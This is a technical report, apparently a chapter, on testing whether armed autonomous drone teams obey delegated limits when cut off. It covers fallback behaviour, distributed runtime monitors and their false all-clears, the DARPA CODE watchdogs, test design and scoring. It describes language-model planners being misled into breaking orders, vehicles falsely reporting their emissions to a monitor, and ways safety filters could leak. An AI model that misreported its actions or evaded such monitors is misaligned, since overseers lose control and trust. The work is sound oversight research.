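After blocking an attack, the drone needs a fallback action, such as circling or landing. Circling keeps it available if contact returns, but drains the battery and makes the drone easier to shoot down. Landing saves energy but may leave a live weapon in a field. Giacomossi and colleagues have a drone land when its satellite navigation becomes too unreliable, which makes sense for search and rescue. If armed drones followed the same rule, an enemy could jam the navigation signal to make them land, then collect the weapons.

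If all six drones lose contact at the same moment and return to base, they may all fly to the same point at once. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone its own altitude for the return. In their design, drones that lose contact with the ground station replan together and continue, and a drone goes home only if it loses its link to the others. The route home may also be unsafe. *Mission (Im)Possible* found that PX4 didn't consistently check whether a new home point was inside a no-fly zone before flying there. In another scenario, the autopilot acknowledged a command to pause but kept flying to its next waypoint, so testers should measure where a drone goes and not rely on the mode it reports.

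A drone that doesn't know where it is needs a more careful fallback. In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) divide the map into squares and have the lost drone keep a list of every square it might be in. It makes only moves that are safe from all of them. For example, if it could be in either of two squares on the northern edge, it won't fly north into the no-fly zone. Once back in the patrol area, it waits for the group to come past. The researchers simulated ten drones in four scenarios, with only one lost at a time. They leave open how several lost drones would avoid one another.

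Some weapons, such as glide bombs, cannot circle or return. Their fallback may be to hit a preset point, as in the first flight of Golden Horde, a US Air Force program for bombs that coordinate after release. That point must stay empty for the whole mission.

When one drone drops out, others may take over its task, which can break a limit on their authority. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, drones bid for tasks based on their distance from the task and their state of health. A damaged drone bids an infinite cost for demanding work, so a healthy one gets it. The bids don't account for whether a drone has permission for the task. A search team doesn't need that, but in an armed team, the nearest healthy drone might take over an attack that a human had approved only for the drone that dropped out. Engineers could prevent this by making the cost infinite for any drone without approval,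 but that might leave no drone able to take the task.

Going home when its radio fails may be acceptable for a drone on an attack, but not for one watching the hospital gate. If the drone on watch leaves, the others may continue to attack launchers on the access road with no warning of approaching ambulances. The team would then have lost the protection that made those attacks acceptable, even though the drone's fallback worked correctly.

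## Checking the team's joint behaviour with monitors

A monitor with data from only one drone can't establish that no drone is watching the hospital gate. That takes a monitor that receives events from several drones. Most monitors report a breach but don't block it.

### How a monitor reads events

A monitor receives a stream of events, such as "drone 2 released a weapon at 14:12:05", and updates its verdict after each one. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) describes a way to do this called progression, which splits a rule into what must hold now and what must hold later. Suppose the team may release at most four weapons before 14:40. After drone 2's release, the remaining rule allows at most three more before that time. After three further releases, it allows none.

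A fifth release breaks the rule, and no later event can undo that, so the monitor can report the breach at once, even in the middle of a mission. With fewer than five releases, the verdict stays "?" until the time window closes, because more releases are still possible. The monitor can then prove that the team kept the limit.

Suppose an order allows the team four weapon releases and each drone carries one weapon. A five-release breach then involves five different drones. A monitor that is missing one of their reports counts only four releases, so it does not detect the breach.

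### Three breaches that no vehicle could detect alone

Kekatos and colleagues built monitors for this problem and tested them on their simulated surveillance team of three aircraft and a ground vehicle. Besides the ban on a complete profile of the protected site, the order required the team to keep two sectors under observation and stay out of a restricted zone. The team also had a shared budget for radio emissions, to make it harder to detect. The researchers misled the language models that planned the vehicles' tasks, and the team broke its orders.

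Monitors checked the team at three levels. Each vehicle had a platform monitor for its own limits, such as how much it could transmit and which sensors it could use. A squad monitor combined reports from vehicles near one another, and a mission monitor combined reports from the whole team.

Each vehicle sent at most 300 bytes, which was under its own limit, and collected one of the four kinds of information that make up a complete profile. All four platform monitors reported no violation. But together the vehicles had exceeded the emission budget and assembled the forbidden profile, and one aircraft had entered a sensitive zone without prior authorisation. (An aircraft could arguably catch the third breach itself, by keeping a list of the permissions it has received and staying out of any zone not on the list.)

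In another version, the team sends 1,200 bytes in total against a budget of 900, and each vehicle may send up to 500. If two vehicles split the work equally, each sends 600 bytes and exceeds its limit, but if four do, each sends 300 and stays within it. The team is over budget however many vehicles share the work, but only a monitor with all their reports can calculate that total.

### Separating "no breach" from "no evidence"

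The mission monitor's verdict has two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". The second grades the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The team's grade is the lowest grade of any vehicle whose reports matter to the rule. If the monitor finds no violation but the evidence is less than sound, the first part becomes "unknown".

To grade the evidence, the monitor has to detect reports that never arrived. Each report has a number, so if the monitor holds reports 6 and 8 from a drone, it is missing report 7. The mission monitor also has a clock that runs whether or not the drones transmit, so it can flag a drone that has gone quiet.

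Kekatos and colleagues compared this monitor with the platform checks and with an ordinary central monitor that treated whatever it received as complete. They ran the mission once with all reports, once with a report about imagery missing, and once with an aircraft jammed:

| Run | Platform checks | Ordinary central monitor | Evidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports arrive | Found none of the 3 breaches | Found 3 | Found 3 |
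| One report lost | Found none | Found 2, gave 1 false all-clear | Found 2, answered "unknown" for 1 |
| One aircraft jammed | Found none | Found 1, gave 2 false all-clears | Found 1, answered "unknown" for 2 |

The evidence-aware monitor and the ordinary one each found six of the nine breaches across the three runs. They differed only in how they reported the other three. This difference matters because a commander might let the mission continue after an all-clear but could pause it after an "unknown".

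Each way of detecting missing reports prevented a different error. When the researchers switched off the check for gaps in the numbering, the monitor gave a false all-clear after the lost report. When they switched off the clock instead, it gave two false all-clears for the jammed aircraft.

They also tested three other group limits, including a cap on the number of aircraft in a zone and a ban on a certain sequence of steps. Across all four scenarios and the same three conditions, the ordinary monitor gave false all-clears for 9 of 18 breaches, while the evidence-aware monitor gave none.

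In 500 missions with randomly chosen vehicles, timing and background activity, the evidence-aware monitor found every planted breach when all the reports arrived. When one necessary report was missing, it never gave a false all-clear, while the ordinary monitor gave one every time. This difference follows almost directly from the design, because the ordinary monitor cannot find a breach without the report that completes the proof. The missions are good evidence that the software works as its designers intended, but they don't measure how often a real team would lose such a report. Kekatos and colleagues also caution against reading their results as a measure of accuracy in operations.

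None of the monitors raised a false alarm on a harmless mission, and the mission monitor raised none in seven scenarios that resembled a breach, such as collecting three of the four kinds of information or collecting all four with approval. Because of these scenarios, the researchers added an exception for approved actions to one of their rules. When they repeated the harmless mission with missing reports, the monitor gave some "unknown" verdicts but no false alarms.

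### What the zero depends on

The study was done entirely in simulation. When the researchers repeated the mission with simulated flight dynamics, they got the same verdicts. Computing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the monitor could check a simulated team of 1,000 vehicles in 1.2 milliseconds.

The monitor also relies on the vehicles' own reports. In one extra test, the vehicles reported sending 800 bytes in total, within the budget of 900, but had actually sent 1,200. The monitor did not detect the false figure until the researchers added a separate radio sensor that measured the true total. When they jammed that sensor, the verdict became "unknown".

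A monitor also needs a time limit after which it treats a silent vehicle's evidence as missing. In 300 simulated missions with unreliable radio links, a limit of two seconds produced about 2.9 false warnings of silence per mission. A limit of ten seconds produced none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect real jamming. The researchers considered five seconds the best compromise, with about 0.5 false warnings per mission.

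The design protects better against false all-clears than against false breaches. A "violation" verdict stands even if some reports are missing, which is correct for a weapon count because a late report can only add to the total. But the rules on the profile and the sensitive zone are broken only if nobody gave permission, so a missing permission record can make a permitted entry look like a breach. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that treating an incomplete stream as complete can produce false violations as well as missed ones. The main tests by Kekatos and colleagues removed a report about imagery and silenced an aircraft, but didn't remove a permission record.

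The researchers claim reliable verdicts only for breaches that a finite set of events can prove and no later event can undo. For example, five releases prove that the team exceeded a limit of four. But no single event proves that nobody was watching the hospital gate, because a delayed report might show that drone 6 was there. A follow-up from November, *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), shows how a monitor can handle such cases. Every drone must confirm that it has reported everything up to a certain time. If none of those reports shows a drone at the gate, the gate was unwatched. Testers could require the same confirmation from the brigade before a monitor reports that an attack had no approval.

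The follow-up also reveals a weakness in the July design, in which a squad's coordinator numbered the reports. The coordinator may be a drone, which the enemy can shoot down. The researchers simulated the destruction of a coordinator along with the reports it had not yet forwarded. Its replacement started a new number sequence, so the lost reports left no gap in the numbering, and the monitor gave false all-clears in all six runs. These false all-clears lasted 22 time steps, until the end of the mission. When each vehicle numbered its own reports, false all-clears still occurred but lasted only seven steps. The July result of zero false all-clears therefore holds only if the coordinators' stored reports survive.

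### Why a monitor needs to be able to answer "unknown"

Suppose that at 14:25 the mission monitor has reports of four weapon releases, and drone 5 has been silent for ten minutes. Drone 5 may have released a fifth weapon while jamming blocked its report, or it may have released nothing. The monitor has the same data in both cases. If it must report either "breach" or "no breach" by 14:26, its answer will be wrong in one of them.

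In the follow-up, Kekatos and colleagues use this argument to prove that no monitor can guarantee a correct, definite answer by a deadline if an enemy can block reports. The proof covers any breach that can only be established using events from at least two drones. The result resembles Gilbert and Lynch's theorem, but it limits what a monitor can conclude rather than what the drones can do.

However, the monitor can limit "unknown" to part of the mission. Each drone can regularly send a short summary with the time and number of its latest report. If the monitor has every report from every drone up to 14:15, it can report "no breach up to 14:15" and leave the verdict open after that. In the test with the destroyed coordinator, this eliminated the false all-clears, and the verdicts lagged the mission by an average of 4.3 time steps. The lag grows during a long silence. At 14:35 the verdict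 may still cover only the period up to 14:15, and a commander who overlooks the time stamp could mistake it for a current all-clear.

The summaries add little traffic. By the researchers' calculation, each takes 24 bytes, compared with 96 for an ordinary report. With four reports per period, leaving out the summaries saved less than 7% of the traffic, but the monitor then gave false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks. Numbering the reports isn't enough to reveal that a drone's last one is missing, because no later report arrives to show the gap. Sending only the summaries produced no false all-clears, but the monitor never detected a breach.

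Drones that leave the team cause a similar problem. If drone 6 was watching the hospital gate and has gone silent, it may have flown home, leaving the gate unwatched, or it may still be there with its link jammed. Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor can't distinguish these cases even if it always knows which drones it can reach. They recommend that a drone send a numbered report when it leaves. That helps with planned departures, but a drone that is shot down usually can't send one.

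A mission monitor cut off from the whole team can therefore report breaches it has already proved and confirm compliance before the silence, but for anything later its verdict can only be "unknown". It also can't tell the drones to stop, so it can't by itself prevent a breach during the silence. Advance shares still work during a silence and make monitoring easier, because a monitor on each drone can check that drone's share using only that drone's events.

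### Monitoring among the drones

The drones can also monitor one another, without a central monitor. In Bauer and Falcone's method, each component of a system has its own monitor, which passes any part of a rule it can't check to another monitor. Suppose no drone may attack a launcher on the bridge until a scout has checked the bridge for civilians. The attacking drone's monitor has a record of a weapon release at 14:18, but none of the scout's check. It sends the unresolved part to the scout's monitor, which can determine whether the check came first. The verdict arrives slightly late, but the drones don't have to send every event to one place. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) reports experiments in which a decentralised method needed up to 60 times fewer messages than a central monitor. Sending fewer messages could help a team that has to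 limit its radio emissions.

Many of these methods assume better radio links than a drone team would have. Bauer and Falcone assume that every message arrives by the next time step. Danielsson and Sánchez (2023), in *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks*, allow messages to take any length of time but assume that none are lost. In a drone team, a message waiting to be sent is lost if the drone holding it crashes.

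*Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (2022) proposes running the same monitor on every member of a system such as a drone swarm. Monitoring then continues when a drone goes silent, although the silence affects the verdict. If a ridge splits the team, the verdict could be misleading, because the monitors on each side have no record of weapons released on the other. Monitors on the drones therefore need the two-part verdict as much as a central monitor does. They can still prove any breach that happens entirely on their side of the ridge, such as two western drones attacking the same launcher when only one is allowed to.

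*Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) goes further by having the monitors change the components' actions before a rule is broken. If two drones were about to attack the same launcher, their monitors could cancel one of the attacks. One version compares every possible correction and chooses the smallest. Another lets each monitor decide locally, which requires less communication but may change more than necessary. Both versions assume that every message arrives, and the system can't move on to its next event until the monitors have dealt with the last one. If drones followed this design literally, a split in the network would leave them waiting for messages that couldn't arrive.

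Changing one drone's action can also affect the others. When a swarm departs from its required sequence of states, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020) adjust the drones responsible, but they note that this is likely to disturb other members. If a correction sends one drone to a new position, its neighbours may have to move to avoid it.

### Reconstructing the mission after landing

The proof that a monitor must sometimes answer "unknown" assumes that it has to answer by a deadline. A tester can instead wait until the drones land, collect their logs and run the same rules over the complete record. This is too late to stop a breach but may be enough for a trial, provided the drones keep their records long enough. In the test with the destroyed coordinator, the monitor eventually reached a verdict in all six runs when vehicles kept each report until the mission monitor had confirmed receiving it.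 It never reached a verdict when vehicles deleted reports as soon as the coordinator had confirmed them.

Collecting the logs can be tedious. *Experiências, Resultados e Reflexões a partir do Gerenciamento de experimentos* (2024), an account of field experiments with drone networks, reports that records were scattered across many memory cards and that retrieving them can take as long as charging the batteries. The small computers on board usually had no battery-powered clock and couldn't set the time over the internet in the field. The researchers instead took the time from each drone's GPS receiver, which an enemy might jam.

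Clock errors matter most for rules about order. Suppose the scout logs the end of its bridge check at 14:18:10.0 and the attacker logs a release at 14:18:10.3. If the two clocks may differ by half a second, the release could have come first. Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, handle this by considering every order of events that the clock error allows. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds in all of them, "violated" if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise, so even a complete set of logs can be inconclusive.

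Considering every possible order can take a long time, so Bonakdarpour and colleagues run a fast approximate check first. Its definite answers are never wrong, so they run the slow exact check only if the first result is "?". On randomly generated recordings, the approximate check was at least 2,000 times faster than the exact one. They also tested it on simulated drones that had to stay apart.

Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, calculate all the moments at which a rule could have held. Their software could process a six-second recording in under six seconds for up to 57 agents with a simple rule, but for only six to nine agents when the rules included time limits. That is probably fast enough to check a team of six drones after landing. Koll and Abbas assume that no agent fails and that testers know the largest possible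 clock error. Testers could estimate this error by setting all the clocks just before take-off and comparing them after landing. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million would be off by about 0.05 seconds after 40 minutes.

The total number of releases doesn't depend on their order, so clock errors affect it only if a release falls close to the start or end of the time window. Lost logs are a bigger problem. If drone 5 crashes and the other five logs show four releases, the verdict remains "unknown" until someone finds the wreck and checks whether its weapon is still attached. Drones that dive onto their targets usually destroy their logs, so they would have to transmit their records before impact or carry a recorder that survives it. Even a complete log contains only what the drone's own sensors and software registered. If drone 5's navigation is off by 30 metres, its logged position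 will be too, so testers also need range instruments that measure its position independently.

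## Designing a trial that cuts the team off

A range safety officer won't let six drones fly a mock attack unless someone on the ground can track and stop them. The trial therefore needs a working radio link to a team that is supposed to be out of contact.

One solution is to leave the radios on and hide the messages from the software under test. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the White Force Network to do this for CODE, a DARPA program on teams of uncrewed aircraft that cooperate under jamming. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how a computer on the ground simulates a jammer and calculates which aircraft the jammer would affect. Software on those aircraft then deletes incoming messages before the team's planning software can read them. The pilots keep a separate control link to each aircraft throughout. According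 to APL, the test director can impose a loss of communications or GPS with software switches at a workstation.

To fake a loss of GPS, the network adds a growing error to the position that the planning software receives, while the autopilot keeps the true position. If the planning software receives a position 30 metres east of the true one, the network shifts every waypoint 30 metres west before sending it to the autopilot. The drone then flies off course just as it would under real jamming, but the autopilot always has an accurate position if the pilots need to take over.

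### Stopping a drone that goes wrong

The CODE aircraft carried two more safeguards. The first was a switch that monitored the pilots' link. If the link failed for longer than a set time, the switch disconnected the planning software so that the pilots could follow their normal procedure for restoring contact. A real loss of contact therefore ended the test of a simulated one. The second was a small separate computer, the watchdog, which checked every command against a list of permitted ones and blocked any others, such as a command to terminate the aircraft.

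The White Force Network grew out of TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), an APL system whose watchdog can also take over the aircraft. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes how the watchdog takes control if an aircraft crosses a boundary, banks too steeply, comes too close to another aircraft or loses its link. At Edwards Air Force Base, engineers gave the watchdog its own processor so that a fault in the planning software couldn't disable it. In one of the ten scenarios there, two small aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to join in and came too close, so the watchdog sent them to separate holding points.

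The watchdog also needs its own measure of position, or it will repeat any error in the drone's GPS receiver. A patent by Scheidt (2016), *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a monitor with its own navigation equipment and radio. Testers could also use the test range's radar. Either would give them an independent record of what the drones did, one that doesn't depend on the drones' own reports or radio links.

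A real ridge that splits the team may also block the safety link to one half of it. If testers discard every run in which the safety link fails, they may discard mostly the hardest runs. It would be better to simulate the ridge over open ground, or to keep a relay aircraft above the real one.

### What the safety equipment can leak or hide

A message still reaches the aircraft before the network software deletes it. In the CODE trials, that software ran on the same computer as the software under test, and the team's messages shared a radio with the test data. If the planning software could read the radio's list of connected aircraft, it might find drone 5 still listed during a simulated split. Scheidt and colleagues report no leaks, but they say that keeping firewalls and ports configured consistently was a challenge throughout. A wrongly configured port could let messages bypass the filter.

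Testers can check for leaks by changing something that one half of the team should have no way to detect. Suppose a simulated ridge separates three western drones from three eastern ones. In one set of runs the western drones release no weapons, and in another they release two. Everything on the eastern side stays the same. If the eastern drones hold fire more often in the second set, information is probably getting through. In simulation, testers can also give a run from each set the same random numbers, and the eastern drones' decision logs should then match line for line. This check requires simulated weapons because an eastern camera could legitimately detect smoke from a real explosion.

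Testers should also fly a few runs with the radios between the drones switched off. The filter removes messages cleanly, whereas real jamming may garble them or let some through. In the CODE design, switching off the shared radio would also have cut off the test data, so the aircraft would need to carry the schedule of simulated events on board.

The watchdog can also hide a breach by preventing it. Suppose staff require the drones, as well as their weapons, to stay inside the ten-kilometre box. If the watchdog turns every drone back at the edge, the trial will record no breaches, whatever the planning software would have done. Testers should put the range's safety boundary well outside the box. If the watchdog steps in 900 metres beyond the edge, a drone flying straight out at 20 metres per second will have been outside for 45 seconds, long enough to record the breach and see whether the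 drone corrects itself. Wide margins need more empty land, but they are easier to justify when nobody is on board. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that test safety policies account for this difference in risk to life.

If the watchdog takes over drone 3, testers know only that it went at least 900 metres too far. They should score the team only up to the takeover, because after that the other five drones will be reacting to an aircraft the watchdog is flying. Alternatively, the network could delete all of drone 3's messages from then on, as if the enemy had shot it down, and the rest of the run would become a separate test of losing a drone.

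Testers also need to score blocked commands. If the planning software orders a release inside the hospital margin and the range's watchdog blocks it, testers should record an attempted breach, because the watchdog won't be there in combat. If the drone's own checker blocks the order, the drone has kept its limit, as long as the same checker will fly on real missions.

### The test matrix

The next step is to decide which conditions to vary. For the attack on the quarry, four of them might be:

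| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| When contact ends | Before any release; after two releases; while one drone is sending its share to another; while a weapon is falling |
| How the team splits | No split; two groups of three; five drones and one; six drones alone |
| The approval | One minute old; twenty minutes old; about to expire; withdrawn, but the message hasn't arrived |
| The surprise | None; a loaded launcher 60 metres outside the box; another launcher appears in the east after the eastern drones have used their shares; families shelter in a school beside a launcher; the drone watching the hospital gate crashes; an unapproved air-defence truck appears |

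This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 384 combinations, or 3,840 flights of six drones if testers repeat each one ten times. They can simulate all of these but fly only a few. If every combination is possible, 24 well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings at least once, such as a five-and-one split with a withdrawn approval. However, they would cover only a quarter of the 96 combinations of surprise, split and time of lost contact, so a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of all three would probably go undetected.

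Scheidt and colleagues doubt that such designs are enough for autonomous systems. The parts of the planning software depend on one another, so it is hard to vary one thing at a time. An adversary can also study the team and choose a sequence of events that no statistical plan would include. Testers could therefore reserve some flights for officers who play the enemy and decide during the mission what to jam and when.

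Several of the surprises are designed so that breaking a limit would help the mission. The launcher outside the box could fire on the convoy, and attacking it would mean exceeding the limit by only 60 metres. The extra launcher in the east gives a drone that still carries a weapon a reason to fire after its half of the team has used up its shares. If a trial has no surprises like these, the drones may keep to their limits only because they have no reason to break them.

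The exact timing of an event can also decide the result. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* describes simulated tests in which a person tried to take control of a drone during takeoff. In 20 tests for each range of delays, the drone failed to respond correctly every time when the command came within the first second, 65% of the time when it came after one to five seconds, and never when it came after five to ten. The command worked reliably only after the autopilot had switched modes, which the developers hadn't known. Testers who always cut contact at exactly 14:20 could miss a similar fault.

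Testers must also check that the planned condition occurred. That study sorts runs into passes, failures and invalid tests, which never reached the intended situation. If the team destroys the last launcher before the simulated jammer comes on, the run can't count as evidence of obedience under jamming. The White Force Network records where every aircraft was in relation to each active jammer, which helps testers make this check.

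### Finding hard cases before the flight

Testers can use simulation to find the settings most worth flying. Suppose a launcher is between 500 and 700 metres from the hospital. With a 40-metre allowance for the weapon's scatter, the drone should attack at 541 metres and hold fire at 539. Testers learn more from flights near 540 metres than from ten flights at 700.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, present a program that searches for such changes. After each batch of simulations, it fits a statistical model that predicts the result for each untried setting and estimates its uncertainty. It then picks new settings where the predicted result changes steeply or the uncertainty is high. On a mathematical test problem with known boundaries, it found nearly all of them with less than half as many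 samples as a method that spreads its samples evenly.

However, going from two variables to three greatly increased the number of samples needed, and a mission with six drones has dozens of variables, so testers would have to choose a few to search at a time. The program also looks for changes in the result, which are not necessarily breaches. If the drones attacked at every distance from 400 to 700 metres, it would find no change, even though every attack below 500 metres would break the limit. The search should therefore also look directly for breaches.

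Another method is fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs or sequences of events. Fuzzing revealed the takeoff fault during 11,160 simulated flights, which took 248 hours. Of these flights, 77 ended in failure, and the researchers traced the failures to 11 causes. Three were errors in the program that scored the flights, one was a fault in the autopilot, and seven were faults in how the drone changed modes. In 18 months of ordinary development, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights, the drone's developers had found only one of the eight real faults. This is good evidence for fuzzing before a trial, though it comes from a single drone system. The three scoring errors also show why testers need to check the scoring program by hand.

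Fuzzing a team takes more work than fuzzing a single drone. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), the search for attacks took longer as the simulated swarm grew, because the drones interacted in more complex ways.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) recommends using simulation to choose flights that bring the system close to failure. After each flight, testers can rerun the simulation with the wind and other conditions that actually occurred, and compare the result with the real flight. If the simulated drone held fire at 539 metres but the real one attacked, the simulation needs correcting before anyone relies on its other results. Testers should also report these flights separately from ordinary missions, because the flights are deliberately difficult.

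Testers can also simulate some events during a real flight. In 2017 APL planned to add simulated vehicles to the list of targets that an aircraft had detected, and to delete real vehicles that a simulated weapon had destroyed. A launcher could then appear anywhere without putting a driver at risk near the drones. But the simulated vehicles enter the list after the image-recognition software has run, so some runs still need real vehicles or decoys to test whether a drone would mistake an ambulance for a launcher.

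### Paired runs

If the team attacks the launcher outside the box while out of contact, the lost link may not be the cause. Testers can check by repeating the run with the same starting positions, launchers and surprise, but with the team in contact. Lutz and colleagues describe a similar option in TACE, where the test director can stop a scenario and repeat it under slightly different conditions.

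The operator needs to follow a script, because a skilled operator acting freely could make the team look better than it is in the runs with contact. The script might have the operator answer every request after 20 seconds, approving those that fit the order and refusing the rest. A third version of the trial, in which the link works but the operator never answers, tests whether the drones need the answers or only the connection. If the team does worse in this version than with no link at all, it may be waiting too long for a reply.

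A second comparison is between one drone and the team. To make it fair, testers can fly one drone with its real software while five simulated teammates follow scripts that keep every limit. The mission stays the same size, but only one drone makes its own decisions. Running both versions with and without contact narrows down the cause:

| When the breach occurs | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| In all four versions | The order, its translation or image recognition |
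| Only without contact, for both the single drone and the team | How each drone handles a lost link |
| Only with the full team, with or without contact | How the drones coordinate or divide the limit |
| Only with the full team out of contact | Shares, counts and other rules for a split |

Testers should repeat each version several times, because wind or random choices in the software can make otherwise identical runs differ. The table can't separate two faults that occur together. If the drones have a bad map and also miscount their weapons, testers may not find the second fault until they fix the map and test again.

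### Measuring breaches and their effects

Suppose the trial has 40 runs. A loaded launcher stands just outside the box in 12 of them, and the team attacks it in three of those 12. That is a breach in 7.5% of all runs but in 25% of the runs where the team had the opportunity. The second figure is more useful, because testers could lower the first just by adding easy runs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
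|---|---|---|
| Breaches per opportunity | Breaches divided by chances to commit one | 3 of 12, or 25% |
| Size of each excess | Metres, seconds or weapons beyond the limit | A weapon lands 470 metres from the hospital, 30 metres inside the margin |
| Duration | Time from the start of the breach to its end | Nobody watches the hospital gate for 90 seconds |
| Needless aborts | Permitted attacks abandoned without good reason, divided by permitted attacks available | 6 of 30, or 20% |
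| Mission result | What the team achieved of the commander's purpose | Three of four loaded launchers destroyed, hospital road open |
| Decision and effect | Share of actions where the drone's log matches the independent record | 38 of 40, or 95% |

Testers should list the largest excess as well as the average, because an average can hide one large excess. If nine weapons land one metre inside the hospital margin and a tenth lands 491 metres inside it, the average excess is 50 metres.

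Comparing decisions with effects reveals two kinds of failure that are otherwise easy to miss. A drone may decide to attack a launcher 620 metres from the hospital, but a navigation error puts the weapon 480 metres away. The independent record would show a breach that doesn't appear in the drone's log. Another drone may aim at a vehicle inside the margin but miss, so that the weapon lands harmlessly outside. The independent record would then show no breach, even though the drone had chosen to attack inside the margin.

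Testers need more than a drone's commands to find out why it made a decision. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends recording what a system perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached its decision. This can help testers tell a software error from a faulty sensor or poor training data. The guidebook warns that the volume of these records can be overwhelming, and that they may still not explain the behaviour of AI components.

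### Why always aborting must fail

A team that flies home whenever it loses contact will never attack the wrong target. If testers count only breaches, it will get a perfect score even though it abandons the mission.

Mullins and colleagues avoid this problem with a simulated underwater vehicle that has to travel around three obstacles to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. They score reaching the goal and returning safely separately, so a vehicle that always turned back immediately might score well for safe return but would fail on reaching the goal.

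Suppose a trial of 40 runs includes 30 permitted attacks that a panel of commanders would have made. Team A aborts all 30 and commits no breaches, while Team B makes 27 and commits one breach. If teams are scored by the share of runs without a breach, Team A wins by 100% to 97.5%. A better rule would set two separate requirements, such as no breach of the hospital margin and at least 24 of the 30 permitted attacks. Team A would then fail, and Team B would pass if its breach was one the staff had decided beforehand to tolerate, such as a weapon landing two seconds late, but would fail if the weapon landed inside the margin.

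An abort is needless only if the information on board the drone was enough to show that the attack was permitted. If its last picture of the launcher is two minutes old, holding fire may be right even though the range's cameras show that the road is clear. Testers should also count it as an abort when a drone keeps circling until the approval expires.

Before the trial, testers can check the scoring by running two dummy programs through the simulated missions, one that always aborts and one that attacks every launcher it finds. If either passes, the scoring needs to change.

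### What US test guidance covers

The 2025 guidebook supports much of this design. It recommends a watchdog during tests, partly because testers can then explore riskier behaviour, and describes automated searches for settings where results change quickly. It also covers failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause problems such as network failures and check how the system recovers. For systems that operate without a human, testers should verify reliable operation "within the scope of the human's commanded intent" and may need more realistic and dynamic scenarios. The guidebook doesn't provide a scoring method for that intent. Its recommended practices are for developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system.

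The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which assesses whether a system works in realistic missions. The methods it recommends include fuzzing and combinatorial testing, the approach behind the 24 flights. It requires test teams to document emergent behaviour and to use simulation to explore failures safely. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers. For a drone team, they could keep some of the surprises secret so that developers can't adjust the software to them.

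The manual covers autonomous systems in general, but it excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. A drone team that plans with a large language model, or with a program that learned to fly by trial and error, would therefore fall at least partly outside it. The behaviour of these planners is also the hardest to predict from their code, so it is most important to test them in flights where contact really ends and breaking a limit would help the team.

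## What published trials have shown

A trial is good evidence of whether a drone team obeys its limits if those limits were definite and the team lost contact, made its own decisions, and left a record that testers compared with the limits. Most published accounts of military trials cover only some of these conditions. Many are news releases from the organisation that built or tested the drones, and their purpose is to announce progress.

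### CODE's flights without communications or GPS

CODE, the DARPA program that used the White Force Network, did cut contact. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. They then had to find and engage targets behind simulated air defences, without communications or GPS for extended periods. Some targets were planned, and others appeared during the mission.

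The aircraft shared what they had found, divided up the objectives and reacted to threats together, with little communication. Losing GPS makes this harder, because each aircraft's estimate of its position can be wrong in a different direction. If one aircraft's estimate is 30 metres too far east and another's is 30 metres too far west, they will report the same launcher at two points 60 metres apart, and the team may send a weapon to each.

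According to DARPA, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" when communications failed. That phrase could mean that they kept working through the planned objectives, or that their choices still served the commander's purpose after the plan no longer fit the situation. If a team at the quarry kept attacking launchers that had already fired all their rockets, it would be following the plan but not the commander's intent.

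The announcement includes no measure of this retention, though DARPA may have reported one elsewhere. A useful measure would be the share of decisions made during the loss of contact that stayed within the aircraft's authority.

It is also unclear from the announcement whether the commander had approved attacks on the targets that appeared during the mission. Under the lost-link rule in the 2012 directive, then in force, the aircraft could attack those targets if they belonged to a group the commander had approved. Otherwise, the aircraft were practising something that would normally have needed senior review before the military could field it.

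In February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew at Yuma with as many as 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) describes four runs in which the test team activated various virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. The aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. DARPA's account doesn't give scores for each run or count breaches or abandoned attacks, so it is evidence that the aircraft completed their mission, but not that they kept to their delegated limits.

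CODE gave drones more authority. Previously, a drone that lost its operator went back to its last programmed mission, which staff could compare with the order, step by step, before take-off. Drones with CODE revise their plans together as targets and threats appear, so staff can't check every step in advance and have to test how the drones decide.

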